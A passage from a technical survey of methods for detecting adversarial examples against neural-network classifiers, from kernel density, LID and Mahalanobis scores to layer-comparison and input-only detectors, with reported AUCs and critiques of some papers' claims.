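Here $\phi(x)$ is the vector of activations, $X_t$ is the set of training images of class $t$, and σ is a constant called the bandwidth. With σ at 1, a training image at a distance of 1 adds 0.37 to the sum, and one at a distance of 3 adds about 0.0001. A low sum means few training images of the predicted class lie nearby. If σ is too small, even clean inputs fall into gaps between the training images, and if it is too large, the density is so smooth that it hardly differs between inputs.

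To check the idea, they tracked the density while BIM altered a few MNIST digits. The density for the correct class fell and the density for the wrong class rose, and the two usually crossed at about the step where the label changed. The method will therefore miss an attack that moves an image close enough to clean examples of the wrong class, because the image will then have a normal density.

Feinman and colleagues therefore added a second score, which measures how much the output varies over 50 runs with random units switched off. They combined the two scores using logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, with weights learned from adversarial examples. They tested the combination on FGSM, BIM, a Carlini-Wagner variant that limits the number of changed pixels, and the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which makes large changes to a few pixels. Over all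 the attacks together, the AUC was 0.926 on MNIST, 0.855 on CIFAR-10 and 0.902 on SVHN. Because the second score is an output-level detector, these figures don't measure how well the first score works alone.

### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Two points can have the same density around them even if their neighbours are arranged quite differently. In *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) illustrate this with a clean point and an adversarial one that have the same kernel density, the same number of neighbours and the same average distance to them. But the neighbours spread out in a different number of dimensions around each point. They call this number the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID).

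For points scattered evenly on a flat sheet, doubling the radius of a circle takes in four times as many of them. In a solid block, doubling the radius of a ball takes in eight times as many. In $m$ dimensions the number grows as $r^m$, so two radii and the counts within them are enough to work out the dimension:

$$m = \frac{\ln(n_2/n_1)}{\ln(r_2/r_1)}.$$

An attack can push an image off the data manifold in any direction. Ma and colleagues therefore expect an adversarial image to have neighbours from the regions of more than one class, and they expect these neighbours together to span more dimensions than any one of those regions does alone.

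They estimate the LID from the distances $r_1, \dots, r_k$ to the $k$ nearest clean images:

$$\hat m(x) = \frac{k}{\ln(r_k/r_1) + \ln(r_k/r_2) + \dots + \ln(r_k/r_k)}.$$

If four neighbours lie at distances of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the estimated dimension is 1.7. If they lie at 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1, it is 5.8. A ball in many dimensions has most of its volume near its surface, so neighbours that are mostly near the largest distance indicate a high dimension.

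The detector computes one such estimate per layer, including the input and the softmax output, by comparing the image with a random batch of 100 clean ones. This gives 26 estimates for the CIFAR-10 network. A logistic regression trained on clean, noisy and adversarial images then combines them, so the method needs examples of an attack.

Ma and colleagues compared it with kernel density on its own. They ran BIM in two versions, one that stopped at the first wrong label and one that always took 50 steps. The AUCs on CIFAR-10 were:

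| Attack | Kernel density | LID |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.649 | 0.824 |
| BIM, stopping at the first wrong label | 0.684 | 0.825 |
| BIM, 50 steps | 0.987 | 0.998 |
| JSMA | 0.858 | 0.959 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.914 | 0.989 |

Both methods were much worse at detecting BIM images that had only just crossed the class boundary than ones the attack had pushed far beyond it. When Ma and colleagues measured each layer separately for the Carlini-Wagner attack, LID distinguished adversarial images only in the last few layers, and best at the softmax output. Part of the detector's success may therefore come from the output rather than the hidden layers.

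The high scores also depended on the test conditions. Ma and colleagues ran the attacks with default parameters and did not search for the strongest version. Lu, Chen and Yu found the method ineffective on adversarial examples built for a different network (*On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, 2018).

### Mahalanobis distance

Kernel density and LID both use ordinary distance, which treats every direction alike. But clean activations in a hidden layer vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, so a small step in a low-variation direction can be far more unusual than a large step in a high-variation one. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by measuring each step relative to the normal variation in its direction.

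Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, built a detector on it. They treat the activations $f(x)$ of each class as a Gaussian cloud with its own centre, and assume that all the clouds have the same shape. From the $N$ training images, of which $N_c$ belong to class $c$, they compute the centres and the shared covariance matrix, which records the shape:

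$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} f(x_i), \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c \sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\big(f(x_i)-\mu_c\big)\big(f(x_i)-\mu_c\big)^{\top}.$$

The suspicion score of a new input is its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest centre:

$$D^2(x) = \min_c\, \big(f(x)-\mu_c\big)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(f(x)-\mu_c\big).$$

Suppose a layer has only two activations and there is one class, centred at $(0,0)$. The activations are uncorrelated and have variances of 1 and 0.01. The point $(0.5, 0.5)$ has a squared distance of

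$$\frac{0.5^2}{1}+\frac{0.5^2}{0.01} = 0.25 + 25 = 25.25,$$

while $(1.5, 0)$ has a squared distance of only $1.5^2/1 = 2.25$. In ordinary distance the first point is the nearer one, at 0.71 from the centre against 1.5. If the cloud really is Gaussian, about a third of clean inputs have a squared distance above 2.25, but only about 3 in a million have one above 25.25.

The example resembles Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundary, where the shortest path across follows a direction in which clean data hardly vary. It also matches what Li and Li saw in low-variance directions. Their concern applies here too, since some of those directions have little effect on the classifier's output.

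The Gaussian assumption has some theoretical support. If the activations in the last hidden layer form such clouds, the probability of each class given the activations has exactly the form of a softmax classifier. But a softmax classifier doesn't guarantee that the activations form such clouds, so Lee and colleagues tested the assumption by labelling each image with the class whose centre was nearest. This was about as accurate as the network's own output.

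In a convolutional layer, they average each feature map to a single number, which keeps the covariance matrix small but discards where in the image a filter responded. Before scoring an input, they also move it slightly closer to the nearest centre by taking a small step along the sign of the gradient. They found that this can widen the gap between normal and abnormal inputs. The step requires a gradient and another forward pass for each layer used, so the full method takes considerably more computation than reading activations that the classifier has already computed.

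The final score is a weighted sum over layers, $\sum_\ell \alpha_\ell M_\ell(x)$, where $M_\ell$ is the negative squared distance in layer $\ell$. A logistic regression learns the weights from clean and adversarial images. For DeepFool, early layers often gave better scores than the last one. This is a little surprising because Wójcik and colleagues found DeepFool images similar to clean ones until the last layers. Both results would make sense if DeepFool causes a shift that is small in ordinary distance but lies in a low-variance direction.

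Lee and colleagues tested their detector on two classifiers, a 34-layer residual network (ResNet) and DenseNet, in which each layer receives the outputs of several earlier ones. They used versions of each for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. When the detector's weights were learned from the same attack used in the test, its AUC was at least 0.996 for FGSM and 0.969 for BIM. It ranged from 0.87 to 0.97 for the Carlini-Wagner attack and from 0.78 to 0.96 for DeepFool. LID had scored 0.989 on Carlini-Wagner examples in Ma and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, but scored only 0.80 and 0.82 on these two networks.

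The Mahalanobis score ignores the classifier's label. If an attacked photograph of a cat still has typical cat activations in some layer, those activations lie close to the cat centre and the photograph gets a normal score there, even though the network classifies it as a dog. Kernel density does use the label, since it compares the photograph only with training images of the predicted class.

### Pooling several scores

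*Unity is strength* (Craighero, Angaroni and colleagues, 2021) goes furthest in pooling scores. It presents ENAD, short for ensemble adversarial detector, which combines the Mahalanobis and LID scores with a third from a one-class support vector machine. The support vector machine learns a boundary around clean activations and measures how far inside or outside it an input lies. The formula for this score resembles kernel density, but it uses a weighted selection of the training images instead of all of them.

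They rescale the activations to have equal variance in every direction before fitting the boundary. In the two-activation example, this multiplies the second activation by ten, so $(0.5, 0.5)$ becomes $(0.5, 5)$, whose ordinary squared distance from the centre is 25.25. Rescaling raised the machine's AUC from 0.826 to 0.902 on one test with Carlini-Wagner examples. This is further evidence that the low-variance directions matter.

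ENAD works in three steps:

1. It takes the activations of four layers, averaged over each feature map.
2. In each layer it computes all three scores, which gives 12 numbers $s_{d,\ell}$ for detector $d$ and layer $\ell$.
3. A logistic regression turns the 12 numbers into the probability that the input is adversarial:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-\beta_0-\sum_{d,\ell}\beta_{d,\ell}\,s_{d,\ell}\big)}.$$

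The detectors are pooled because they make different mistakes. Craighero and colleagues found many adversarial images that one detector caught and another missed. On DenseNet, the most useful layer was a middle one for FGSM and the last one for BIM, while for DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack it depended on the dataset.

The ENAD experiments used the same networks, datasets and four attacks as Lee and colleagues, which gave 24 combinations. When the regression was trained and tested on the same attack, ENAD had the best AUC in 22 of them, counting one tie. The gains were largest on the hardest attacks. On DenseNet with CIFAR-10, for instance, ENAD scored 0.894 against DeepFool, while the best single detector scored 0.852.

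### Which detectors need adversarial examples

Most of the methods that model clean activations still use attacks somewhere, usually to decide how much each layer should count:

| Detector | Source | What it learns from clean images | What it learns from adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | Metzen and colleagues | Nothing separately | All of the detector's weights |
| Cascade | Li and Li | PCA directions and normal spread | The classifier at each stage |
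| Kernel density | Feinman and colleagues | Stored activations and bandwidth | Nothing if used alone; two weights if combined with output variation |
| LID | Ma and colleagues | Distances to a batch of clean images | Number of neighbours and layer weights |
| Mahalanobis | Lee and colleagues | Class centres and covariance | Layer weights and the size of the input step |
| ENAD | Craighero and colleagues | Everything in the three underlying models | Settings of the three models and the weights that combine them |

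Lee et al. and Craighero et al. both tested detection when the defender has only FGSM examples and the attacker uses a different method. The Mahalanobis detector performed fairly well, with an AUC that stayed above 0.95 for BIM and above 0.86 for the Carlini-Wagner attack. DeepFool caused the largest drop, from 0.957 to 0.722 on ResNet with SVHN.

ENAD's performance fell more. It was the best in only 7 of the 18 combinations with an unseen attack, while the one-class support vector machine on its own was the best in 9. On DenseNet with CIFAR-100, ENAD's AUC for BIM fell from 0.995 to 0.603, though its Mahalanobis component alone scored 0.981. The LID component scored 0.315, so it tended to rate adversarial images as less suspicious than clean ones. Craighero and colleagues point out that the best weights depend on the attack, and that choosing them for an unknown attack may be impossible.

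A detector trained on one attack can rank images in reverse order when tested on another. Lee and colleagues tested a detector that combines kernel density with the classifier's confidence, using DenseNet and CIFAR-10. It had an AUC of 0.968 when trained and tested on BIM. When trained on FGSM and tested on BIM, its AUC was 0.031, so it ranked nearly every adversarial image as safer than nearly every clean one. Ma and colleagues saw the same reversal with the output-variation score. They explain that BIM can push an image so far past the class boundary that the network is more certain about it than about a clean image. A detector that has learned to flag uncertainty will then rate such an image as safe.

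A detector that learns everything from attacks can lose more accuracy on attacks it wasn't trained on. *Robust Detection of Adversarial Attacks by Modeling the Intrinsic Properties* (Zheng and Hong, 2018) reproduces another group's results for a Metzen-style network trained on the L-infinity version of BIM. The network scored 98 out of 100 on that attack but 49 on both DeepFool and a weaker version of BIM, where guessing would give 50.

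Their own detector, I-defender, uses no adversarial examples. It fits a mixture of several Gaussians to each class's activations in a fully connected layer, and flags an input if its activations are too unlikely under the mixture for the class the network chose. The threshold also comes from clean images. When it was set to accept 95% of the training images, I-defender scored between 79 and 88 on each of the six attacks in the comparison. That is well below the trained network's best result, but an operator who doesn't know which attack to expect would probably prefer I-defender.

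*A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, July 2026) extends the Mahalanobis approach from adversarial examples to text written by language models, hidden watermarks in such text, and false statements. It also addresses a weakness in how Lee and colleagues describe the clean data. A few corrupted images in the clean set can distort an ordinary average or covariance matrix, which makes every distance unreliable.

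Zhang and colleagues instead search for the most compact subset of $h$ images, meaning the one whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, and compute the centre and covariance from those images alone. A second version discards individual activations instead of whole images. Each class also gets its own covariance matrix, though all the matrices share a common component. For a class with $n$ images, they prove that corrupted images can shift the estimates only by a limited amount unless they make up at least a fraction $(n-h+1)/n$ of the class. With 1,000 images, that fraction is half when $h$ is 501 and about a quarter when $h$ is 750.

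This protects the detector against bad reference data, which is a separate problem from unseen attacks. The detector still ends with a classifier trained on the scores of both clean and adversarial inputs. But each input has only one score, its distance to the nearest class, so training can do little more than set a threshold. That threshold could be too high or too low for an unfamiliar attack, but the detector doesn't rely on 12 weights whose balance could be wrong for that attack, as ENAD does.

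## Detectors that compare layers with one another

An altered photograph of a cat can produce activations that are typical of cats in a network's early layers and typical of dogs in its late ones. A detector that scores each layer separately can miss this attack. It has to compare the layers, because only the mismatch between them reveals the attack.

### Deep k-nearest neighbours

One way to compare layers is to check whether images of the same class surround the input in all of them. In *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, Papernot and McDaniel (2018) store the activations of the training images at every layer. For a new input, they find the $k$ training images with the most similar activations in each layer, and count how many have a label other than a candidate class $j$. The total over all layers is the nonconformity of $j$:

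$$\alpha(x,j) = \sum_{\ell} \big|\{\, i \in N_\ell(x) : y_i \neq j \,\}\big|,$$

where $N_\ell(x)$ is the set of neighbours in layer $\ell$.

The method also computes nonconformity for clean images held back from training, using each image's correct class. The credibility of class $j$ is the share of these images whose nonconformity is at least as high as the new input's for that class. The method outputs the class with the highest credibility instead of the network's own label. An operator can reject the input if even that credibility is low.

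For example, in a network with four layers and $k = 5$, the altered cat photograph might have five cats as neighbours in the first layer, four cats and a dog in the second, one cat and four dogs in the third, and five dogs in the fourth. That makes ten cats and ten dogs, so the nonconformity is 10 for either class. If only 12 of 1,000 held-back images have a nonconformity of 10 or more, the credibility is 1.2%. A clean photograph with 18 dogs among its 20 neighbours has a nonconformity of 2 for "dog" and a much higher credibility.

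Papernot and McDaniel reason that a misclassified image starts out in its correct class, so some layer must have moved it to another class. They found that credibility was below 10% on geometrically distorted images and on images from unfamiliar classes, while the softmax output for these images was 20–50%. Credibility was also low on adversarial examples from existing attacks. A later section covers the attacks they designed against the method.

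Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) later reported less favourable results for deep k-nearest neighbours in *A Few Large Shifts*. On CIFAR-10, its AUC was 0.62 against both FGSM and the Carlini-Wagner attack, and 0.51 against PGD, barely better than guessing. On ImageNet, with a different classifier, the AUC was 0.89 against FGSM, 0.69 against Carlini-Wagner and 0.78 against PGD. The PGD result on CIFAR-10 may be due to the way the method adds up neighbours across layers. Pócoš and colleagues found that a PGD image's neighbours can belong almost entirely to the wrong class after several layers. If this happens in most layers, those neighbours outnumber the ones from the early layers, and the wrong class looks well supported.

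### Following an input's path between classes

Adding up the labels also discards their order, which Katzir and Elovici (2018) keep in *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations Through Spatial Behavior in Activation Spaces*. They use PCA to reduce each layer's activations to at most 100 numbers, then label the input at each layer based on its five nearest neighbours in that reduced space. The result is a sequence of labels such as cat, deer, cat, cat, dog.

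Clean images change label too, mostly in the early layers, where the classes still overlap. Katzir and Elovici therefore use clean images to estimate the probability $P_i$ that the label changes between layer $i-1$ and layer $i$. They score a new input by the log-likelihood of its changes,

$$LL(x) = \sum_i \big[\, s_i \log P_i + (1-s_i)\log(1-P_i) \,\big],$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if the label changes at that step and 0 if it doesn't. The detector flags an input whose likelihood is too low. The formula treats the changes as independent of one another.

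Suppose a network has four steps with change probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.01. An image that changes label only at the first step has a likelihood of

$$0.4 \times 0.8 \times 0.95 \times 0.99 \approx 0.30,$$

while one that changes only at the last step has a likelihood of

$$0.6 \times 0.8 \times 0.95 \times 0.01 \approx 0.005.$$

Both images changed label once, but the late change is about 66 times less likely. The score doesn't depend on which classes are involved, so a late change from cat to dog counts the same as one from cat to truck.

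Katzir and Elovici tested the detector on Carlini-Wagner examples with randomly chosen target classes, using an attack that was not designed to evade the detector. The AUC was 0.91 on MNIST and 0.92 on a 34-layer CIFAR-10 classifier. On CIFAR-10, adversarial images changed label more often than clean ones through most of the network, rather than switching class once in a late layer.

The CIFAR-10 network misclassified 30–40% of the clean images that the detector flagged, compared with 6.3% of clean images overall. An operator might welcome false alarms on misclassified images, since the network's label was wrong anyway. When Katzir and Elovici counted only correctly classified images, the AUC rose to 0.95.

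Carrara, Falchi and colleagues followed up their nearest-neighbour score with a detector that records an input's path through the layers in more detail. They chose a reference point for each class in each layer and measured the input's distance from each one. These distances can show that an image lies almost halfway between two classes, which a single label per layer would hide. Adversarial images tended to drift away from the reference points. Carrara and colleagues tested the detector against common attacks and left attackers who know about it to future work.

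### Layer Regression

Nearest-neighbour detectors have to store training images and search through them at every layer. Layer Regression, which Mumcu and Yilmaz (2024) introduced in *Detecting Adversarial Examples*, replaces the search with a small neural network that predicts late activations from early ones. It works as follows:

1. The defender picks three layers from the middle three-fifths of the classifier, takes a fixed slice of each layer's activations and joins the slices into one vector, $v(x)$.
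2. Using only clean images, the defender trains a regressor $f$ with two hidden layers to predict the activations $u(x)$ of the classifier's last hidden layer from $v(x)$.
3. The defender sets a threshold at a chosen percentile of the regressor's errors on clean images.
4. For each new input, the detector computes the mean squared error over the $D$ activations in $u(x)$ and flags the input if the error exceeds the threshold:

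$$s(x) = \frac{1}{D}\,\|f(v(x)) - u(x)\|_2^2.$$

On a clean photograph of a cat, the detector uses the early activations to predict cat-like late activations, and the real ones match. On the altered photograph, the early activations are still mostly those of a cat, so the detector again predicts cat-like late activations. The real ones are those of a dog, so the error is large. Training requires neither class labels nor adversarial examples.

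The slices keep the regressor small. For DeiT, a vision transformer, Mumcu and Yilmaz take 200 values from each of the first four vectors in a layer, so three layers supply 2,400 numbers. On ImageNet, they trained each regressor on 40,000 images and tested it on images from another 10,000. The average AUC over six classifiers, two datasets and seven attacks was about 0.98. The classifier had labelled all the clean test images correctly, so this figure excludes the classifier's ordinary mistakes, which caused many of Katzir and Elovici's false alarms.

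The same design works on sound. Mumcu and Yilmaz attacked a speech recogniser with FGSM and reported a detection AUC of 0.99. In one example, the recogniser got 40% of the words wrong on an attacked clip and 50% wrong on a clean one. The detector's regression error was still much higher for the attacked clip, at 1.6 compared with 0.13, so in this example it was responding to something other than a poor transcription.

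Layer Regression is also fast, taking 0.0004 seconds per image on a desktop computer with a high-end graphics card. In *Universal and Efficient Detection of Adversarial Data*, the journal version of the work, Mumcu and Yilmaz (2025) compare it with EPS-AD, a detector that relies on a large image-generating model and takes 2.9998 seconds. They report a speed-up of 1.3 million times, but the ratio of their timings is about 7,500.

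The choice of early layers matters a great deal. Mumcu and Yilmaz tried four choices on a DeiT classifier for CIFAR-100, against PGD and PIF, an attack that perturbs the image patch by patch:

| Layers given to the regressor | AUC, PGD | AUC, PIF |
|---|---|---|
| First attention layer | 0.697 | 0.744 |
| 5th, 6th and 7th | 0.867 | 0.972 |
| 8th, 13th and 17th | 0.751 | 0.746 |
| Last attention layer | 0.567 | 0.521 |

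They recommend picking three layers at random from the middle three-fifths of the network. But both three-layer choices in the table come from that range, and their AUCs against PIF differ by more than 0.2. On ImageNet, the 8th, 13th and 17th layers of DeiT gave an AUC of 0.997 against PGD, so the best layers may differ between datasets.

The AUCs for the 5th to 7th layers also match the main results for that classifier to three decimals, so Mumcu and Yilmaz appear to have chosen the layers using the same attacks and images they reported results on. A defender with no adversarial examples couldn't choose layers this way, even though the regressor itself trains only on clean images.

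### Does the last layer always change more than the first?

The 2024 preprint includes a theorem to explain why the method works. Let $d_1$ be the largest change that an attack causes to any activation in the first layer, and $d_n$ the largest change to any final output. Under the theorem, $d_n > d_1$ for every network with more than one layer, provided that the loss rises with the distance between the output and the correct label.

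The proof begins with the attacker's goal of changing the output as much as possible while keeping the change to the input small. That goal doesn't determine how large the change in the first layer is. To fill the gap, Mumcu and Yilmaz cite Goodfellow and colleagues for the claim that an aligned perturbation grows as it moves through the layers, which is what the theorem was supposed to establish.

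A simple change to the weights produces a counterexample. For any positive number $c$, a ReLU satisfies $\sigma(cz) = c\,\sigma(z)$. Multiply the first layer's weights $A_1$ and added vector $b_1$ by $c$, and divide the second layer's weights $A_2$ by $c$. The first two layers then compute

$$\sigma(cA_1x + cb_1) = c\,h_1, \qquad \sigma\!\left(\tfrac{1}{c}A_2\,(c\,h_1) + b_2\right) = h_2.$$

The first layer's activations are $c$ times as large, but every later layer's are unchanged. The change $d_1$ therefore becomes $c\,d_1$, while $d_n$ stays the same. If $d_1$ was 0.05 and $d_n$ was 0.9, setting $c$ to 20 raises $d_1$ to 1.0, and the inequality no longer holds.

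Some value of $c$ does this whenever the attack changes the first layer at all, because the final outputs are probabilities and $d_n$ therefore can't exceed 1. The rescaled network gives every input the same scores as the original, so it has the same adversarial examples. It also has the same training loss, so the theorem's condition on the loss can't rule out the rescaled network.

The 2025 version restates the theorem as a conjecture. Mumcu and Yilmaz now assume that the classifier is highly accurate, a condition the rescaled network meets if the original does. They also assume that the first layer's activations stay close to their clean values, which is already much of the conclusion.

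Their measurements avoid the problem of scale by dividing each change by the combined size of the clean and adversarial activations. On an ImageNet classifier under PGD, this relative change was larger in the last hidden layer than in the first. This pattern is common in trained networks, as the measurements by Liao and colleagues also suggest, but it can't hold for every network. For example, adding a unit to the last hidden layer that always has the same huge activation and has zero weight in the output would leave the network's scores unchanged but shrink the relative change in that layer towards zero.

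### A condition that does hold

A larger change in the late layers doesn't guarantee a larger regression error. Suppose the last hidden layer has a single activation, which is 5 for the clean image, and the regressor predicts 3 from the early layers, an error of 2. If an attack lowers the activation by 2, to 3, and hardly affects the early layers, the error falls to about zero. The attacked image is then more normal by this measure than the clean one.

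The triangle inequality shows how large the change has to be. Let $x$ be the clean image and $x'$ the adversarial one, and write

$$e = \|f(v(x)) - u(x)\|, \qquad e' = \|f(v(x')) - u(x')\|,$$
$$\Delta_u = \|u(x') - u(x)\|, \qquad \Delta_f = \|f(v(x')) - f(v(x))\|.$$

Here $e$ and $e'$ are the clean and adversarial errors, $\Delta_u$ is the change in the late activations and $\Delta_f$ is the change in the regressor's prediction. One route from $u(x')$ to $u(x)$ goes through the two predictions, and it can't be shorter than the direct one:

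$$\Delta_u \le e' + \Delta_f + e, \qquad\text{so}\qquad e' \ge \Delta_u - \Delta_f - e.$$

The adversarial error is therefore certain to exceed the clean error if

$$\Delta_u > 2e + \Delta_f.$$

With a clean error of 2 and a prediction that moves by 0.5, the late activations must change by more than 4.5. Rescaling the first layer doesn't affect this condition if the regressor's first layer is rescaled to match, because all four quantities are distances in the last hidden layer.

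A real detector compares the error with a threshold $h$, not with the error on the clean original, which it does not have. Detection is certain if $\Delta_u > h + e + \Delta_f$. With a threshold of 4 in the same example, $\Delta_u$ must exceed 6.5. These conditions cover the worst case, in which the attack moves the late activations straight towards the prediction. If the attack moves them at a right angle to the existing error and the prediction does not change, the new error is $\sqrt{e^2 + \Delta_u^2}$, so any movement increases the error.

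The condition also helps to explain the results for different layers. A regressor that reads the last attention layer can predict the final activations accurately, so $e$ is small. But the attack has already changed that layer, so the prediction changes too and $\Delta_f$ is large. The attack changes the first layer only slightly, so a regressor that reads it has a small $\Delta_f$, but it has to approximate nearly the whole classifier with a small network, which makes $e$ large. Reading the 5th to 7th layers is a compromise. A regressor with a very small $e$ and a very small $\Delta_f$ would itself be close to a robust classifier, a difficulty discussed in a later section.

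Most of Mumcu and Yilmaz's tests use attacks that ignore the detector. The 2025 version adds a PGD attack that is also designed to keep the regression error low. A later section covers it with the other adaptive attacks.

### Predicting early layers from the last one

Yun and colleagues prove the same kind of condition for a detector that works in the opposite direction. They train small networks on clean images to reconstruct several earlier layers from the last hidden layer. The detector's score combines the average reconstruction error with a measure of how unevenly the error is spread across the layers, because they expect an attack to disturb a few layers much more than the rest.

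To check that expectation, they compared clean images with altered copies at every layer. If $d_k$ is the average squared change per activation in layer $k$, the growth from one layer to the next is roughly

$$A_k = \frac{d_{k+1}}{d_k}.$$

They first measured how large this ratio gets at each step for harmless alterations, such as cropping, flipping and random noise. Across 12 combinations of dataset and classifier, the ratio exceeded this harmless range at one or more steps for 87.5% of attacked images and 3.6% of harmlessly altered ones. On average, an attacked image's largest ratio made up 70% of the sum of all its ratios.

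The comparison with harmless alterations is the stronger evidence. Multiplying one ReLU layer's activations by $c$ and compensating in the next layer multiplies one ratio by $c^2$ and divides the following one by $c^2$, so the share of the largest ratio depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. The range of ratios for harmless alterations shifts by the same factor as the ratio being compared with it, so the 87.5% and 3.6% figures are unaffected by that choice.

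On a 110-layer CIFAR-10 classifier, the reconstruction score had an AUC of at least 0.999 against FGSM and the Carlini-Wagner attack, 0.969 against PGD, and 0.854 against Square, an attack that changes random square patches and needs no gradients. The method can't check the classifier's final scores, because there is no later layer to reconstruct them from. Yun and colleagues therefore add a second score, which measures how much the classifier's output changes when the image is slightly transformed, relative to the change in its hidden layers. This score was high for some attacked images that showed no unusual growth at any step. The combined detector did much worse against attackers who knew about it.

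A threshold set on clean images is reliable only while new clean images resemble them. When Yun and colleagues aimed for a false positive rate of 5%, they got 5.6% on new images from the same source. After severe but harmless changes to the images, the detector flagged too many of them, and they had to set a new threshold using clean images with the same kind of changes.

### Graphs of a forward pass

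Layer Regression reduces the comparison between layers to a single error. *NeuroTrace* (Ben Hmida, Hailemariam and colleagues, 2026) keeps much more of the forward pass by turning it into a graph. Each node represents a unit or, in a convolutional layer, a feature map. Nodes store the average activation, the overall size of the activations and the share that are zero or near zero. Edges connect nodes in successive layers and store the classifier's learned weights. The graph leaves out nodes with weak activations, so different inputs produce different graphs.

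A second neural network then classifies the graph as clean or adversarial. In each of three rounds, it updates every node using the average of that node's neighbours. It then averages all the nodes and computes the probability of an attack. Unlike Layer Regression, this detector learns from adversarial examples.

Ben Hmida and colleagues tested the detector on a 20-layer CIFAR-10 classifier with six attacks, three of which use the classifier's gradients. For each attack, they trained it on 800 clean and 800 adversarial images and tested it on 200 of each. The AUC was at least 0.994 for every attack. At a false positive rate of 1%, which is only two of the 200 clean images, the detector caught 89% to 99% of the adversarial images, depending on the attack.

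They also trained the detector on the gradient-based attacks and tested it on the others, then did the reverse. The AUC was at least 0.997 in every case. The true positive rates in this test are all multiples of one-thirtieth, so there were probably about 30 adversarial images per attack. The detector also separated clean from adversarial inputs perfectly on two malware classifiers, each tested with one attack.

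These attacks were easier to detect than most. Their perturbation budget went up to 0.3 on the 0–1 scale, nearly ten times the 0.031 common in CIFAR-10 experiments, and Metzen and colleagues had found that larger perturbations are easier to detect. None of the attackers knew about the detector. Ben Hmida and colleagues haven't yet tested the detector without its edges. The edge weights come from the classifier and are the same for every input, so the summaries of individual layers might account for most of the result.

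The graphs also need a lot of storage and computing time. One CIFAR-10 image produces about 2,300 nodes and 109,000 edges, which take up 5.3 megabytes. The measured extraction time is 16–21 seconds per image, although another passage in the paper gives 15–25 milliseconds. Ben Hmida and colleagues recommend the method for offline work such as investigating an incident, which is consistent with the longer time.

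### Moving a detector to another network

All these detectors depend on the activations of one classifier, so an operator who replaces the classifier also needs a new detector. In *GraphRectify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) try to carry over part of what the old detector learned.

Their graph has only four nodes, one for each of four stages of the classifier. At each stage, they average every feature map and convert these averages into a vector of 128 numbers. The strength of the connection between two nodes depends on the cosine similarity of their vectors, so the connections change with the input. A small network passes information between the nodes and computes a suspicion score from the nodes, their connections and how much connected nodes differ.

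To move the detector, Vashagh and Razavi-Far keep this network fixed and train a new conversion from the new classifier's activations into node vectors. They also run the old classifier on the same image and use its node $v_i^{\text{old}}$ to correct the new one:

$$\tilde v_i = v_i^{\text{new}} + 0.1\,\tanh\!\big(R_i(v_i^{\text{new}}, v_i^{\text{old}})\big).$$

Here $R_i$ is a small trained network. The output of tanh lies between −1 and 1, so no entry of the node can change by more than 0.1.

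They tested moving a detector from one classifier to another in three cases, using CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10 (a set of photographs with fewer labelled examples). The attackers knew about the detector and tried to fool both it and the classifier, with a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale. The adapted detector had an average AUC of 0.877, compared with 0.840 for a detector trained from scratch on the new classifier. Without adaptation, the old detector scored 0.299, so it tended to rank clean images as more suspicious than adversarial ones.

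The benefit of transferring a detector depended on how much data was available for the new classifier. With 1% of the training data, the transferred detector scored 0.764 and the one trained from scratch scored 0.789. With 5% or more, the transferred detector was better on average. The method is meant to save relearning, but it did not help at 1%, where a defender has the most to gain from reusing an old detector. The gain was largest on SVHN (0.938 against 0.819) and in the move to MobileNetV2, a classifier with a quite different design (0.850 against 0.781).

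The operator must keep running the old classifier alongside the new one, which adds a full forward pass for every image. The old classifier may also have weakened the attacks. Vashagh and Razavi-Far describe its nodes as detached, meaning that gradients don't pass through them in training or in use. If the attacks ran on the same code, their gradients left out one of the routes by which a pixel affects the suspicion score. The detector trained from scratch has no blocked route, so part of the difference between 0.877 and 0.840 could come from the weaker attacks rather than from the transfer.

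## Detectors that see only the input or only the output

A detector that reads only the pixels doesn't have to change when the operator replaces the classifier. It works even if another company owns the classifier and keeps its internals closed, and one copy can protect several classifiers. It can also reject an image before any classifier processes it. A detector that reads only the final scores doesn't need the hidden layers either, but the classifier has to run first, often many times.

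### Late principal components

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, looked for perturbations in the directions along which clean images hardly vary. They applied PCA to the pixels of the training images and rescaled every component to have the same variance among clean images:

$$z = \Sigma^{-1/2} U^{\top} x.$$

Here $x$ is the image minus the average training image, the columns of $U$ are the principal components in order of decreasing variance, and $\Sigma$ is a diagonal matrix of those variances. The suspicion score is the variance of the last entries of $z$, which for a CIFAR-10 image are entries 2,500 to 3,072.

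Like the Mahalanobis distance, the rescaling magnifies small steps in directions where clean images hardly vary. *Efficient detection of adversarial images* (2020) gives an intuitive reason to look at the late components: a person would notice changes to the leading ones.

The score had an AUC of 1.000 against FGSM on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Against an attack that takes repeated small steps, the AUC was 1.000 on MNIST, 0.928 on CIFAR-10 and 0.924 on Tiny-ImageNet. On MNIST, every FGSM image had a score more than 10 billion standard deviations from the average for clean images.

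Carlini and Wagner traced the extreme MNIST result to the images' borders. The creators of MNIST centred each digit in a larger black frame, so the border pixels are almost always exactly zero. The last principal components consist mostly of these pixels, and the last 74 of the 784 components account for less than $10^{-30}$ of the variance. An attack that turns the border faintly grey moves the image in directions in which clean images barely vary, and the rescaling magnifies the change enormously. The detector was mainly checking whether the border was black, so an attacker could evade it by leaving the border alone.

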